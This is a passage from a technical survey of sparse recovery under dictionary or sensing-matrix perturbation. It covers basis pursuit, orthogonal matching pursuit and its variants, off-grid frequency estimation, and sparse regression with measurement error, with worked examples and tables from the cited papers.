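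Tang, Chen and Gu (2013), in *On the Performance Bound of Sparse Estimation with Sensing Matrix Perturbation*, investigated how much better any other method could do. They assumed that the entries of E are independent Gaussian variables with variance s². Each measurement then has a total noise variance of s²‖z*‖² + σ², where σ² comes from the sensor. An oracle that knows the support and fits the coefficients by least squares has a mean squared error of

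(s²‖z*‖² + σ²) × trace((D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹)

where D_S contains only the active atoms. For Herman and Strohmer's matrices with 10 active atoms, this gives a relative error of about 0.29 times the perturbation, a little under a third of what basis pursuit achieved. Herman and Strohmer suggest using basis pursuit only to find the support and then refitting the coefficients by least squares, which would close most of this gap whenever the support is right. They did not test it.

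The noise variance depends on ‖z*‖, so the size of the noise carries information about the code that the oracle does not use. Tang and colleagues show that, for estimators that are unbiased near the true code, their lower bound on mean squared error is at most about a fraction 1/k below the oracle's error, or a tenth for 10 active atoms. So when E is random and unknown, a more detailed model of the noise offers little improvement over least squares on the correct support.

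### Small coefficient errors and wrong supports

Basis pursuit can return a code with a small coefficient error but the wrong support, even when its tolerance equals the exact length of E z*. In the two-atom dictionary whose first atom is 10 degrees off, δ = 0 and ρ = 0.174, just under the 19 percent ceiling. For the observation (1, 0), E z* has length 0.174, and basis pursuit with that tolerance returns (0.880, −0.041). The coefficient error is only 0.13, far below the theorem's bound of 9.6, but the code wrongly includes the second atom.

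A threshold can remove small false coefficients. If the total error is at most r, no false coefficient exceeds r, and every true coefficient larger than 2r stays above r. A threshold at r therefore removes all false atoms but may remove true atoms with coefficients of 2r or less.

In the simulation with 10 active atoms and a 5 percent perturbation, the average error corresponds to r ≈ 0.15. On average, 2.4 of the 10 normally distributed coefficients are smaller than 2r in magnitude. The average is 0.5 for a 1 percent perturbation and 4.5 for a 10 percent one. These figures are conservative because they allow for the entire error falling on one coefficient. Still, a 5 percent error in the coefficients can leave the status of several weak atoms uncertain.

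### When the tolerance is wrong

The stability theorem assumes that the user has a valid bound on the size of the perturbation. In the two-atom example, other tolerances give the following codes:

| Tolerance | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | −0.176 | 0.18 |
| 0.087 | 0.948 | −0.109 | 0.12 |
| 0.174, the length of E z* | 0.880 | −0.041 | 0.13 |
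| 0.227 | 0.839 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.349 | 0.683 | 0 | 0.32 |

If the tolerance is too small, basis pursuit fits part of E z* with false atoms. Too large a tolerance shrinks the true coefficient, and at a tolerance of 1 the code is all zeros. The coefficient error is smallest at a tolerance of about 0.12, below the true error level, but the false atom disappears only at 0.227, well above that level.

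Brugiapaglia, Adcock and Archibald (2017), in *Recovery guarantees for compressed sensing with unknown errors*, studied tolerances below the true noise level. Their noise term includes unknown discrepancies between the model and the data, so E z* can be part of it. For a k-sparse code, they bound the error by

a ε + b √L max(‖n‖ − ε, 0)

where n is the total noise, a and b are constants, and L grows slowly, as a power of logarithms, with the number of atoms and with k. Underestimating the noise therefore adds an error in proportion to the shortfall, and recovery does not suddenly collapse. The result covers matrices built by random sampling from certain orthogonal systems, such as randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix. It also requires k to be at most on the order of the square root of the number of atoms, up to logarithmic factors.

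The type of matrix also matters in practice. Brugiapaglia and colleagues recovered codes with 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000 from measurements with noise of Euclidean norm 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, basis pursuit was robust for both Fourier and Gaussian measurements. With a tolerance of zero, its accuracy depended strongly on the number of measurements, and as that number approached 1,000, recovery became much less stable with Gaussian measurements than with Fourier ones. A nearly square Gaussian matrix shrinks vectors in some directions almost to zero, so fitting the noise exactly there requires large coefficients.

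In another test, they approximated a function of ten variables from 50 noisy samples, using 581 candidate polynomials. Underestimating the noise did less harm than overestimating it when the standard deviation was 0.1, but underestimation became more harmful when the standard deviation was 1. Cross-validation, which chooses the tolerance by testing the fit on samples held back from the recovery, came close to the best value at the lower noise level and did slightly worse at the higher one.

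### Separate encoding and decoding matrices

In compressed sensing, one matrix physically produces the measurements and another represents it in the decoding software. Herman and Needell (2010), in *Mixed Operators in Compressed Sensing*, treat the dictionary error as the difference between the two. In their genetic screening example, laboratory staff pool DNA samples by pipette, which introduces errors with a standard deviation of about 3 percent into the matrix. If the relative perturbation is also 3 percent, basis pursuit's guarantee applies as long as the matrix's own restricted isometry constant is below 0.33. They prove a similar linear bound for CoSaMP, a greedy method related to OMP, but the bound holds only for perturbations of up to about 5 percent.

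The difference between the matrices does the harm, since randomness by itself can even be useful. *Smoothed analysis in compressed sensing* (2025) proves that adding a random matrix can give a rather arbitrary matrix the null space property with high probability. A matrix has this property if, in every nonzero vector that it sends to zero, any k entries account for less than half of the sum of absolute values. Basis pursuit then recovers every k-sparse code from noiseless data, but the decoder must use the matrix with the random part added. In *Sensing Matrix Sensitivity to Random Gaussian Perturbations in Compressed Sensing*, Lavrenko, Römer and colleagues perturbed a matrix with optimised coherence and simulated recovery with OMP. Recovery became worse even when the decoder had the perturbed matrix, and noticeably worse still when it had only the original.

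Many systems have two matrices on the encoding side as well. A signal D* z* is sparse in a dictionary, and the hardware multiplies it by a measurement matrix A. If the user's versions of these are D* + E and A + F, the product is wrong by

A E + F D* + F E

Herman and Strohmer's theorem can treat this sum as a single perturbation, but only if A D* has a small restricted isometry constant, which is impossible when the dictionary has very similar atoms. Aldroubi, Chen and Powell (2012), in *Perturbations of measurement matrices and dictionaries in compressed sensing*, keep the two errors separate and aim to recover the signal instead of its code. They show that the recovered signal is stable under errors in both matrices. One of their conditions is a null space property adapted to the dictionary. Chen also proves this property sufficient for stable recovery in *Stability of compressed sensing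 for dictionaries*.

*A null space analysis of the L1 synthesis method* (2013) gives a similar result for basis pursuit, which searches for a code and then multiplies it by the dictionary. If a perturbation makes two identical atoms slightly different, the dictionary can lose the property that guarantees exact recovery, but the signal error remains small when the perturbation is small.

### Why the frequency grid fares so much worse

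Chi and colleagues found basis pursuit sensitive to mismatch, while Herman and Strohmer found it stable. Much of this difference comes from the size of the errors. Even with the phases aligned, a tone a quarter of a cell from the nearest grid frequency differs from that frequency's atom by 45 percent of the tone's norm, and a tone half a cell away differs by 85 percent. Herman and Strohmer's 19 percent ceiling corresponds to an offset of about a tenth of a cell. Chi and colleagues' bound is informative over nearly the same range, and both bounds are roughly linear in the mismatch there.

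A structured error can also produce stronger false atoms than a random error of the same size, because it can be concentrated on a few atoms. In a dictionary of 64 perpendicular atoms, a random error of length 0.05 spreads over all of them, and the largest resulting coefficient is typically about 0.014. If a tone's offset causes an error of the same length, leakage puts about 0.028 on each of the two neighbouring atoms.

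The two analyses also measure success differently. Chi and colleagues look at how far the signal's code in the assumed basis is from being sparse, while Herman and Strohmer start from the sparse code z* in the true dictionary and treat as noise everything the wrong dictionary adds.

An off-grid tone is easier to correct, however, because its perturbation is structured and adds only one unknown. Herman and Strohmer's simulated E has 65,536 independent entries, far too many to estimate from 128 measurements. Yang and colleagues distinguish robust recovery, in which the error grows with the perturbation and remains even without sensor noise, from robustly stable recovery, in which the error is at most proportional to the sensor noise. Herman and Strohmer's result is an example of robust recovery.

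## Orthogonal matching pursuit with inexact atoms

Basis pursuit optimizes over all atoms at once, and Herman and Strohmer's bound limits the overall error of the resulting code. OMP selects one atom at a time and never removes any, so a dictionary error that changes a single selection can permanently add a wrong atom to the support. Dictionary error can also keep OMP running after it has found every true atom.

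### The first pick

Suppose all atoms in both dictionaries have length 1 and each supplied atom lies within distance η of its true counterpart. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 2.9 degrees. The observation is a noiseless weighted sum of k true atoms. We number the atoms so that atom 1 has the largest coefficient, and scale the signal so that this coefficient has magnitude 1.

OMP begins by computing the inner product of x with every supplied atom. Two unit vectors a distance η apart have an inner product of 1 − η²/2, so atom 1 receives at least that much from its own true counterpart. Each of the other k − 1 active atoms can take away at most μ + η, where μ is the coherence of the true dictionary and η allows for the displacement. An inactive atom has no counterpart in the signal, but each of the k active atoms can contribute up to μ + η to its inner product. OMP is therefore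 certain to pick an active atom first if 1 − η²/2 − (k − 1)(μ + η) exceeds k(μ + η), that is, if

1 − η²/2 > (2k − 1)(μ + η)

Without displacement, this is the familiar coherence limit k < ½(1 + 1/μ). For μ = 0.01 it allows 50 active atoms, but a displacement of 0.05 reduces the number to 8:

| Displacement η | Angle | Largest k, condition above | Largest k, sharper condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 50 | 50 |
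| 0.01 | 0.6° | 25 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 8 | 23 |
| 0.174 | 10° | 3 | 6 |

This worst-case condition is pessimistic because it allows an atom's error to point in the direction of every active atom at once, which is impossible when the atoms are nearly perpendicular. The signal has length at most L_k = √(k(1 + (k − 1)μ)), so an error of length η can change an atom's inner product with the signal by at most ηL_k. Replacing (2k − 1)η by η(L_k + L_{k−1}) gives the sharper condition in the last column.

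Typical errors do far less harm. Suppose 50 atoms are active with coefficients of 1 and random signs, every overlap between true atoms is 0.01, and the errors have length 0.05 and random directions in 10,000 dimensions. Both conditions fail, yet an inactive atom's inner product with x is typically about 0.07, compared with about 1 for an active atom.

### Later picks

After the first pick, OMP refits the coefficient and subtracts the scaled supplied atom from the signal. The residual still contains the part of the true atom that the supplied atom cannot represent, and this part can be larger than the contribution of another, weaker true atom.

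For example, take three perpendicular true atoms and the observation (1, 0.04, 0), so that atoms 1 and 2 are active. The supplied atoms 2 and 3 are correct, but atom 1 is tilted slightly towards atom 3, at (0.99875, 0, 0.05). OMP correctly picks atom 1 first, which leaves a residual of about (0.002, 0.04, −0.05). Atom 3 now has the largest inner product with the residual in magnitude, so OMP picks it next. If the user knows that k = 2 and stops there, the code wrongly includes atom 3 and misses atom 2.

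### When to stop

Users who do not know k often stop OMP once the norm of the residual falls to the expected norm of the measurement noise or below. As in the two-atom example, E z* can keep the residual norm above that level even after OMP has found all the true atoms, and OMP then adds false ones.

We can roughly estimate how many for a dictionary of 64 perpendicular atoms, five of them active with equal coefficients, when every supplied atom is off by 0.05 in a random direction. Sensor noise is negligible, but the user has set the stopping threshold at 0.01 to allow for it.

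| Length of the signal | Residual after the five true atoms | False atoms added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.048 | about 34 |
| 10 | 0.48 | about 53 |

There are so many false atoms because the residual is spread over all the remaining atoms, and each atom removes only a little of it. Herman and Needell point out that a stronger signal makes this worse, because E z* grows with the signal.

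Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan (2013), in *Perturbed Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, observed this failure in simulations of sinusoids whose sampling times jittered around their nominal values. In one run with 25 active atoms, OMP returned 167. Across a range of sparsity levels, the number it returned stayed near two-thirds of the largest possible number of independent atoms.

A threshold that allows for E z* would stop OMP earlier, but its correct value depends on the unknown code. Fannjiang and Tseng (2012), in *Compressive Radar with Off-Grid Targets*, include such an allowance in a variant of OMP. They give each grid point a second atom, the derivative of the first with respect to position, so that a combination of the two approximates a target slightly off the grid. Their method stops when the residual norm falls to the combined size of the noise and the remaining gridding error, which the user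 has to supply. Without noise or gridding error, it finds all s targets if (4s − 1)μ < 1, where μ is the coherence of the enlarged dictionary. For μ = 0.01, this guarantees recovery of up to 25 targets, half the 50 guaranteed for OMP at the same coherence.

### A guarantee for all k picks

Ding, Chen and Gu (2013), in *Perturbation Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proved a condition under which OMP finds the whole support in its first k picks. They measure the dictionary error by ρ_k, the same relative perturbation that Herman and Strohmer used, and the sensor noise by its length relative to the noiseless signal, here called ν. For a k-sparse code, they combine the two in the quantity

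h = 1.23 (ρ_k + ν) ‖z*‖ / (1 − ρ_k)

Let z_min be the magnitude of the smallest nonzero coefficient. OMP recovers the support exactly if the supplied dictionary's restricted isometry constant for (k + 1)-sparse codes satisfies

δ_{k+1} < (1 − 3h/z_min) / (√k + 1)

The error in the coefficients is then at most h/√(1 − δ_k). If the code has a tail of small coefficients, h includes an extra term for the tail, and the guarantee covers the positions of the k largest coefficients.

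The proof starts from x = D z* + w, where w = e − E z* has length at most h. If every pick so far is correct, the current code differs from z* only on the true support. The residual is then D times that difference, plus the same w, so the effect of the dictionary error does not accumulate across steps. The proof then compares the inner products of active and inactive atoms with this residual. The √k appears because the signal may be spread evenly over k atoms, which leaves each with a modest inner product.

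The right-hand side is positive only if z_min > 3h. With a 5 percent perturbation and no sensor noise, every active coefficient must therefore exceed 19 percent of the length of the whole code. Even if all coefficients are equal, this is impossible for more than 26 active atoms. For equal coefficients, the restricted isometry constant must be below these values:

| Active atoms | No perturbation | 1% | 5% |
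|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Unequal coefficients make the condition much harder to meet. When ten coefficients come from a normal distribution, as in Herman and Strohmer's simulation, the smallest in magnitude is typically under 3 percent of the code's norm. The theorem then requires a perturbation below about 0.7 percent, even for perpendicular atoms.

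The limit on δ is strict even without perturbation because it falls as k grows. Basis pursuit, by contrast, needs only a fixed limit of 0.414 for 2k-sparse codes. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier result that a Gaussian matrix needs on the order of k² log(m/k) measurements to meet OMP's condition. The theorem also describes the code only after exactly k picks, so it does not help a user decide when to stop.

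### How tight the conditions are

To test their theorem, Ding and colleagues constructed cases in which OMP fails although the restricted isometry constant is only slightly above the theorem's limit. A simplified, noiseless version has five perpendicular true atoms, of which the first four are active with coefficient 1. The supplied dictionary is correct except for the fifth atom, which is tilted equally towards the other four and equals (0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 0.854). Its inner product with the observation (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) is 1.04, compared with 1 for each active atom, so OMP picks the inactive fifth atom first.

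E z* is zero in this example because the only inexact atom is inactive. An error in an atom that the signal doesn't use can therefore still make OMP select the wrong support. The tilt needed to cause this shrinks as more atoms become active. With 100 equal coefficients, tilting an inactive atom by just under 6 degrees in the worst direction is enough.

For four active atoms, the theorem guarantees success below δ = 0.33, and the example fails just above 0.5. For 100 active atoms, the two values are 0.091 and 0.1, so the bound on δ can be improved only slightly. The theorem's allowance for errors is looser, and Ding and colleagues' examples show that it may overstate the effect of w by a factor of up to about 3 when k is large. They also note that an error matrix proportional to D* can make w as long as their bound allows. But such an error leaves the support unchanged, so the error that makes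 w longest need not be the one that harms OMP most.

### Codes that decay quickly

The limit on δ is looser when the coefficients decay quickly. Ding and colleagues show that if each coefficient, in decreasing order of magnitude, is at least α times the next, k in the limit can be replaced by a smaller number that is always below (α + 1)/(α − 1). For α = 2 this bound is 3, so without perturbation the requirement is about δ < 0.37, however many atoms are active.

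If α is large enough, OMP also finds the atoms in order of size. α must be at least 1.57 with δ = 0.1 and no error, and at least 2.2 with h equal to a tenth of the smallest coefficient.

Fast decay also makes the requirement on the perturbation stricter, however, because h grows with the norm of the whole code, while z_min is its smallest entry. With ten active atoms and α = 2, the largest coefficient is 512 times the smallest, and the perturbation must be below 0.05 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for ten equal coefficients. OMP may find the large coefficients in order but miss the small ones because the dictionary error masks them.

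### Methods that can drop an atom

In the five-atom example, a fifth pick would complete the support, and the refit would give the false atom a coefficient of zero. OMP stopped after four picks cannot make this correction. Three other greedy methods can, because they reconsider the whole support in every round:

- **CoSaMP** adds the 2k atoms most correlated with the residual, fits all the candidates by least squares and keeps the k largest coefficients.
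- **Subspace pursuit** adds k atoms, fits the candidates, keeps the best k and fits those again.
- **Iterative hard thresholding** adjusts all coefficients to reduce the residual, as the Lasso iteration does, and then sets all but the k largest to zero.

Chen and Gu (2012), in *Oracle-order Recovery Performance of Greedy Pursuits with Replacement against General Perturbations*, proved that after enough rounds the error of each method is at most a constant times ‖w‖. They compared this with the error of the least-squares oracle. If the relevant restricted isometry constant is 0.1, their formulas give:

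| Method | Required constant of D | Multiple of ‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|
| CoSaMP | δ_{4k} ≤ 0.171 | 15.1 |
| Subspace pursuit | δ_{3k} ≤ 0.206 | 9.9 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | δ_{3k} ≤ 0.353 | 2.9 |
| Least squares on the true support | δ_k < 1 | 1.05 |

All four errors are proportional to ‖w‖, but the constants differ considerably. Chen and Gu also show that for some codes and perturbations the oracle's own error grows in proportion to ‖w‖, so no better order is possible in the worst case.

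A bound on the coefficient error also gives a condition for recovering the correct support. A k-sparse code with the wrong support misses at least one true atom, so its error is at least z_min. With a 5 percent perturbation, no sensor noise and constants of 0.1, the error of iterative hard thresholding is at most about 15 percent of the code's norm, so its support is correct if every nonzero coefficient exceeds that in magnitude. This threshold is slightly better than the 19 percent that Ding and colleagues need for OMP, and the limit on δ does not tighten as k grows.

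The bounds do not predict which method works best in practice. Chen and Gu simulated 512 by 2,048 Gaussian matrices, perturbing both the matrix and the measurements by 5 percent, and ran 1,000 trials for each k from 1 to 20. Errors grew almost linearly with k. Iterative hard thresholding has the smallest constant and the mildest condition, but it failed first, at around k = 20.

All three methods need k as an input. If k is too small, they leave out real atoms, and if it is too large, the restricted isometry condition may fail. Teke and colleagues treated k as unknown and ran CoSaMP with increasing values until the residual met the stopping threshold. CoSaMP then used about 90 percent of the largest possible number of independent atoms, even more than OMP. The ability to drop atoms does not help when the user keeps raising k to fit E z*.

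### Excluding the neighbours on a fine grid

On a fine frequency grid, OMP tends to report one off-grid tone as several neighbouring ones. Fannjiang and Liao prevent this with band-excluded OMP (BOMP). An atom's coherence band is the set of atoms whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold τ. After each pick, BOMP excludes the chosen atom's band and the bands of all atoms in it. The second layer is necessary because the chosen atom may lie at the edge of the true tone's band.

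They prove that each atom BOMP returns lies in the band of a different true object if the objects are far enough apart and

τ(5s − 4) x_max/x_min + 5‖e‖/(2x_min) < 1

Here s is the number of objects, x_max and x_min are the magnitudes of the strongest and weakest, and e includes the gridding error. The guaranteed separation is at most three Rayleigh lengths, however fine the grid. The guarantee depends strongly on the dynamic range, x_max/x_min. With ten objects, τ = 0.01 and no errors, the strongest object can be at most about 2.2 times as strong as the weakest.

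BLOOMP, Fannjiang and Liao's improved version of BOMP, adds local optimisation. After each pick it goes through the chosen atoms one by one, tries replacing each with the other atoms in its band, and keeps whichever leaves the smallest residual. This lets the method correct an early choice that was slightly wrong because of a neighbouring object. Fannjiang and Liao could not prove a stronger guarantee for BLOOMP than for BOMP, but it did much better in their simulations.

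One experiment used ten objects with random phases, placed at random positions at least three Rayleigh lengths apart, and a grid with 20 points per Rayleigh length. It had 100 measurements with 1 percent noise and was repeated for 100 trials. A trial succeeded if every reconstructed object was within one Rayleigh length of a true one. OMP worked only at a dynamic range of about 1, where the objects have equal strength. BOMP worked up to about 5 and BLOOMP up to about 120.

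In the test where ℓ1-analysis needed more than 200 measurements, BLOOMP needed about 40. Its advantage over BOMP disappeared when the external noise was large. Band exclusion cannot handle the two tones at 9.25 and 9.75 cycles, because choosing an atom for one would exclude the atoms needed for the other.

### Moving the atoms

Perturbed OMP (POMP), which Teke and colleagues proposed in 2013, corrects the atoms as it chooses them. After each pick, it rotates all the chosen atoms towards the residual, up to a maximum angle that the user sets, and then refits the coefficients. In the run where OMP returned 167 atoms, POMP recovered the correct 25. But when sensor noise was larger than the dictionary error, OMP and CoSaMP did about as well as POMP.

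POMP tends to return fewer atoms than OMP, but it sometimes returns too few. In the two-atom example whose first learned atom is 10 degrees off, the observation (1, 0.364) contains both true atoms and lies at an angle of 20 degrees. If POMP is allowed to rotate atoms by 10 degrees, it can turn the first learned atom to fit this observation exactly and stop. It then misses the second atom, which is more than a third as strong as the first.

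A parametric version restricts how the atoms can move. In radar, for example, an atom depends only on a target's delay and its Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by its motion. In *Sparse Delay-Doppler Image Reconstruction under Off-Grid Problem*, Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan (2014) select one atom at a time and, after each selection, adjust these two parameters for every atom selected so far. They fit the coefficients by least squares, compute how the residual changes with each parameter, and take a small step that reduces it. They repeat this until the parameters settle, keeping each one within its grid cell. The procedure may end in a local minimum because the problem is not convex.

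The method was tested on nine targets, all off a grid of 279 points, with 186 samples taken at random times and noise at about 6 percent of the signal's amplitude. It reconstructed the scene accurately without knowing the number of targets, while OMP with the same stopping rule produced many false targets. It also located two targets less than a grid cell apart in both delay and Doppler shift, which band exclusion could not have separated. Greedy methods can also search a continuum of atoms, as *Newtonized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for High-Resolution Target Detection* (2024) does for radar targets.

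## Sparse regression on predictors measured with error

Statisticians call sparse coding with a wrong dictionary an errors-in-variables problem. They try to explain a response, such as blood pressure, with a few of many predictors, such as the activity of thousands of genes. The response, with one entry per patient, is the observation x. The true predictor values form D*, with a row for each patient and a column for each predictor, and the regression coefficients are the code z*. Instruments record D = D* + E, and the analyst regresses x on D. *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty* (Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, 2010) gives an example from finance in which x holds a fund's daily returns, the columns of D hold the returns of hundreds of assets, and the support of z* is the set of assets the fund owns.

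Each patient a study recruits adds a row with new measurement errors. If errors in different rows are independent, their average effect becomes predictable as the number of rows d grows, though the individual errors stay unknown. An analyst who knows that average effect can subtract it.

### One predictor

Suppose a predictor's true value is 1 or −1, equally often, and the response equals the true value, so the true slope is 1. The instrument adds an error of 0.5 or −0.5, independent of the true value. The true variance is then 1 and the error variance is 0.25. Four cases are equally common:

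| True value | Error | Recorded value | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The least-squares slope is the sum of recorded value times response, divided by the sum of squared recorded values. That is 4/5, or 0.8.

In general, the errors cancel in the numerator of the least-squares slope because they are unrelated to the response, but the denominator contains their squares, which do not cancel. If the true predictor has variance 1 and the error has variance s², the slope is multiplied by 1/(1 + s²). Statisticians call this attenuation bias. Increasing the sample from a thousand patients to a million makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 0.8.

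A slope of 0.8 is the right one for predicting the response from another equally noisy recording. The mean squared error of a slope b is then (1 − b)² + 0.25b², which is 0.20 for b = 0.8 and 0.25 for the true slope of 1. The bias matters when the goal is to learn how strongly the predictor itself is related to the response, or which predictors are related to it.

### A second predictor that looks active

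Now take two predictors with true variance 1 and correlation r. Only the first affects the response, with a coefficient of 1. The instrument records the first with error variance 0.25 and the second exactly. With unlimited data, the least-squares coefficients c₁ and c₂ solve

1.25 c₁ + r c₂ = 1

r c₁ + c₂ = r

| Correlation r | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
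| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The second predictor, though inactive, gets a coefficient because it carries information about the first one's true value that the noisy recording has lost. When the correlation is above about 0.88, the second predictor gets the larger coefficient. An analyst would then name the wrong predictor as the main one, and a larger sample would only make the mistake look more certain.

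### The Lasso with unlimited data

Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, proved that the ordinary Lasso inherits this bias. If the penalty per sample goes to zero as the sample grows, the Lasso's code converges to

(Σ* + Σ_E)⁻¹ Σ* z*

where Σ* is the covariance matrix of the true predictors and Σ_E that of the errors. This is also the limit of least squares. Without measurement error, Σ_E is zero and the limit is z*.

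A larger penalty can remove the false predictor, but it also shrinks true coefficients and deletes small ones. Take r = 0.5 and let λ be the penalty per sample. With exact predictors, the Lasso shrinks the first coefficient to 1 − λ. The second predictor's covariance with the residual is then 0.5λ, which is below λ, so any positive penalty excludes it. With the noisy first predictor, that covariance is 0.1 + 0.4λ, so λ must be at least 1/6 to exclude the second. At λ = 1/6, the first coefficient shrinks to 0.67, and the Lasso deletes any active predictor that is uncorrelated with the other two and has a coefficient below 1/6. As in the two-atom example, the required penalty grows in proportion to the code.

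Sørensen and colleagues give the condition under which this leftover of 0.1 disappears. Let A stand for the active predictors and I for the inactive ones, and let Σ_D = Σ* + Σ_E. The condition is

Σ_D(I,A) Σ_D(A,A)⁻¹ Σ_E(A,A) − Σ_E(I,A) = 0

In the example, the left-hand side is (0.5/1.25) × 0.25 = 0.1. This condition, together with some others, ensures that the Lasso finds the right support with probability approaching 1, and the analysis by Sørensen and colleagues suggests that it is essentially necessary in large samples. It holds if the active predictors are uncorrelated with the inactive ones, in both their true values and their errors, but the researchers consider this unlikely in most applications. It also holds if Σ_E is proportional to Σ*, because every coefficient then shrinks by the same factor.

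One further condition is that the inactive predictors must not resemble the active ones too closely. Measurement error can make this condition easier or harder to meet. With five active predictors whose coefficients share the same sign, and a correlation of 0.5 between all predictors, the relevant measure of resemblance is 0.83 and must stay below 1. Independent errors with variance 0.25 weaken the correlations and lower the measure to 0.77, but errors correlated at 0.9 raise it to 0.87.

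### A tolerance that grows with the code

Instead of asking the user for a fixed tolerance, as basis pursuit does, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov's matrix uncertainty selector lets the tolerance grow with the candidate code. If no entry of E exceeds γ in magnitude and the response is free of noise, the selector minimises

‖z‖₁ subject to |x − D z| ≤ γ‖z‖₁ in every entry

The true code always satisfies the constraint, because each entry of E z* is a sum of coefficients multiplied by numbers of magnitude at most γ. The user has to know γ but not the size of the code.

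In the two-atom dictionary whose first atom is 10 degrees off, the largest entry of E is 0.174. With γ set to this value, the selector returns (0.863, 0) for the observation (1, 0) and (8.63, 0) for the observation (10, 0). Both supports are correct with the same γ, whereas the Lasso needed a different λ for each signal. If the user underestimates γ as 0.1, the code for (1, 0) becomes (0.916, −0.061), which wrongly includes the second atom.

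When the response also contains noise, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov limit the average product of each predictor with the residual instead:

|Dᵀ(x − D z)/d| ≤ (1 + γ)γ‖z‖₁ + ε in every entry

Here ε allows for the response noise, and the true predictors have a mean square of 1. Without the term in γ, this is the Dantzig selector, which is closely related to the Lasso.

For the noiseless version, they prove that the error ‖ẑ − z*‖ is at most 4γ‖ẑ‖₁/κ, where κ is small if the true dictionary maps some codes concentrated on a few atoms close to zero. If the coherence is low enough and the true coefficients are large compared with γ‖z*‖₁, setting the small coefficients of ẑ to zero recovers the support and signs of z*. For five equal nonzero coefficients and a coherence below 1/30, this guarantee requires γ to be below about 0.068.

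In their simulation, the selector performed well outside that range. Each trial had 100 samples of 500 Gaussian predictors, scaled to a mean square of 1, and the recording cut off every value beyond ±0.9. Five coefficients equalled 0.5 and the response noise was small. Over 100 trials, the Lasso selected 98 predictors on average and never found the exact support, while the matrix uncertainty selector with γ = 0.1 found it 95 times. With ten active predictors, the same setting found the exact support only 14 times, and its squared coefficient error was 1.39, about twice the Lasso's 0.72. The selector also had the advantage of searching only codes with no negative coefficients, although Rosenbaum and Tsybakov report that this restriction does not explain the good results.

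The selector's main weakness is that γ must be at least as large as the largest entry of E. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the largest of 50,000 entries is typically about 2. The guarantee also stays proportional to the size of the errors however many samples the analyst collects, as do the worst-case bounds for basis pursuit.

### Subtracting the error covariance

Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, use the average effect of the errors instead of their largest possible size. The Lasso depends on the data only through the matrix G = DᵀD/d and the vector g = Dᵀx/d, because it minimises

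½ zᵀG z − gᵀz + λ‖z‖₁

up to a constant. Errors that are independent of the true predictors and the response noise leave g correct on average. But they add Σ_E to the average of G, so Loh and Wainwright replace G by

Ĝ = DᵀD/d − Σ_E

With one predictor, this changes the denominator from 1.25 to 1 and the slope from 0.8 to 1. With two predictors and r = 0.5, it restores the coefficients (1, 0).

When there are more predictors than samples, the subtraction makes the problem non-convex, and without a further constraint it has no minimum. For example, with one patient, two predictors both recorded as 1, and an error variance of 0.25 for each, G has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and Ĝ has the rows (0.75, 1) and (1, 0.75). Codes of the form (t, −t) don't affect the fit, but the corrected objective for them is −0.25t² + 2λ|t|, which falls without limit as t grows. With 100 patients, 500 predictors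 and the same error variance, Ĝ has 400 directions of negative curvature.

Loh and Wainwright add a limit R on ‖z‖₁ and run projected gradient descent:

z ← project( z − (Ĝ z − g)/η )

Here 1/η is the step size, and "project" moves the result to the nearest code with ‖z‖₁ ≤ R. In general, such a method can stop at a poor local minimum. They prove that this is very unlikely here if d is at least a constant times k log m. The harmful directions spread over many predictors, so a code along one of them has a large ‖z‖₁ relative to its length, and the limit R keeps it short. The iterates converge at a geometric rate to within about the statistical error of every global minimum. In their experiments, descents from ten random starting points converged to the same code.

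For independent predictors with variance 1, the error of that code is at most a constant times

√(1 + s²) (s + σ) ‖z*‖ √(k log m/d)

where σ is the standard deviation of the response noise. Quadrupling the sample halves the bound, so the bias is gone. The bound still grows with ‖z*‖, and even a response without noise leaves an error proportional to s.

Sørensen and colleagues compared this corrected Lasso with the ordinary one on 100 samples of 500 predictors. Ten predictors were active, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. They chose the tuning parameters by cross-validation and averaged the results over 200 trials. In the correlated design, the predictors formed ten blocks of 50, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours in a block.

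| Predictors | Error variance | Method | True predictors found | False predictors | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | Lasso | 7.5 | 34.3 | 2.80 |
| Independent | 0.2 | Corrected | 7.2 | 19.8 | 2.05 |
| Independent | 0.4 | Lasso | 6.4 | 28.0 | 3.80 |
| Independent | 0.4 | Corrected | 5.8 | 12.0 | 3.01 |
| Correlated | 0.4 | Lasso | 6.4 | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Correlated | 0.4 | Corrected | 4.4 | 11.4 | 4.00 |

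The correction removed many false predictors, but most of the predictors it kept were still false, and in the correlated design it also dropped two true ones. The independent design satisfies the condition for recovering the correct support as the number of samples grows, so its false predictors come from having only 100 samples. With an error variance of 0.4, E z* has a variance of about 16 in each response, compared with 0.01 for the response noise. The correction subtracts an average, which removes the bias that E z* causes but not this random variation.

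### Making the problem convex again

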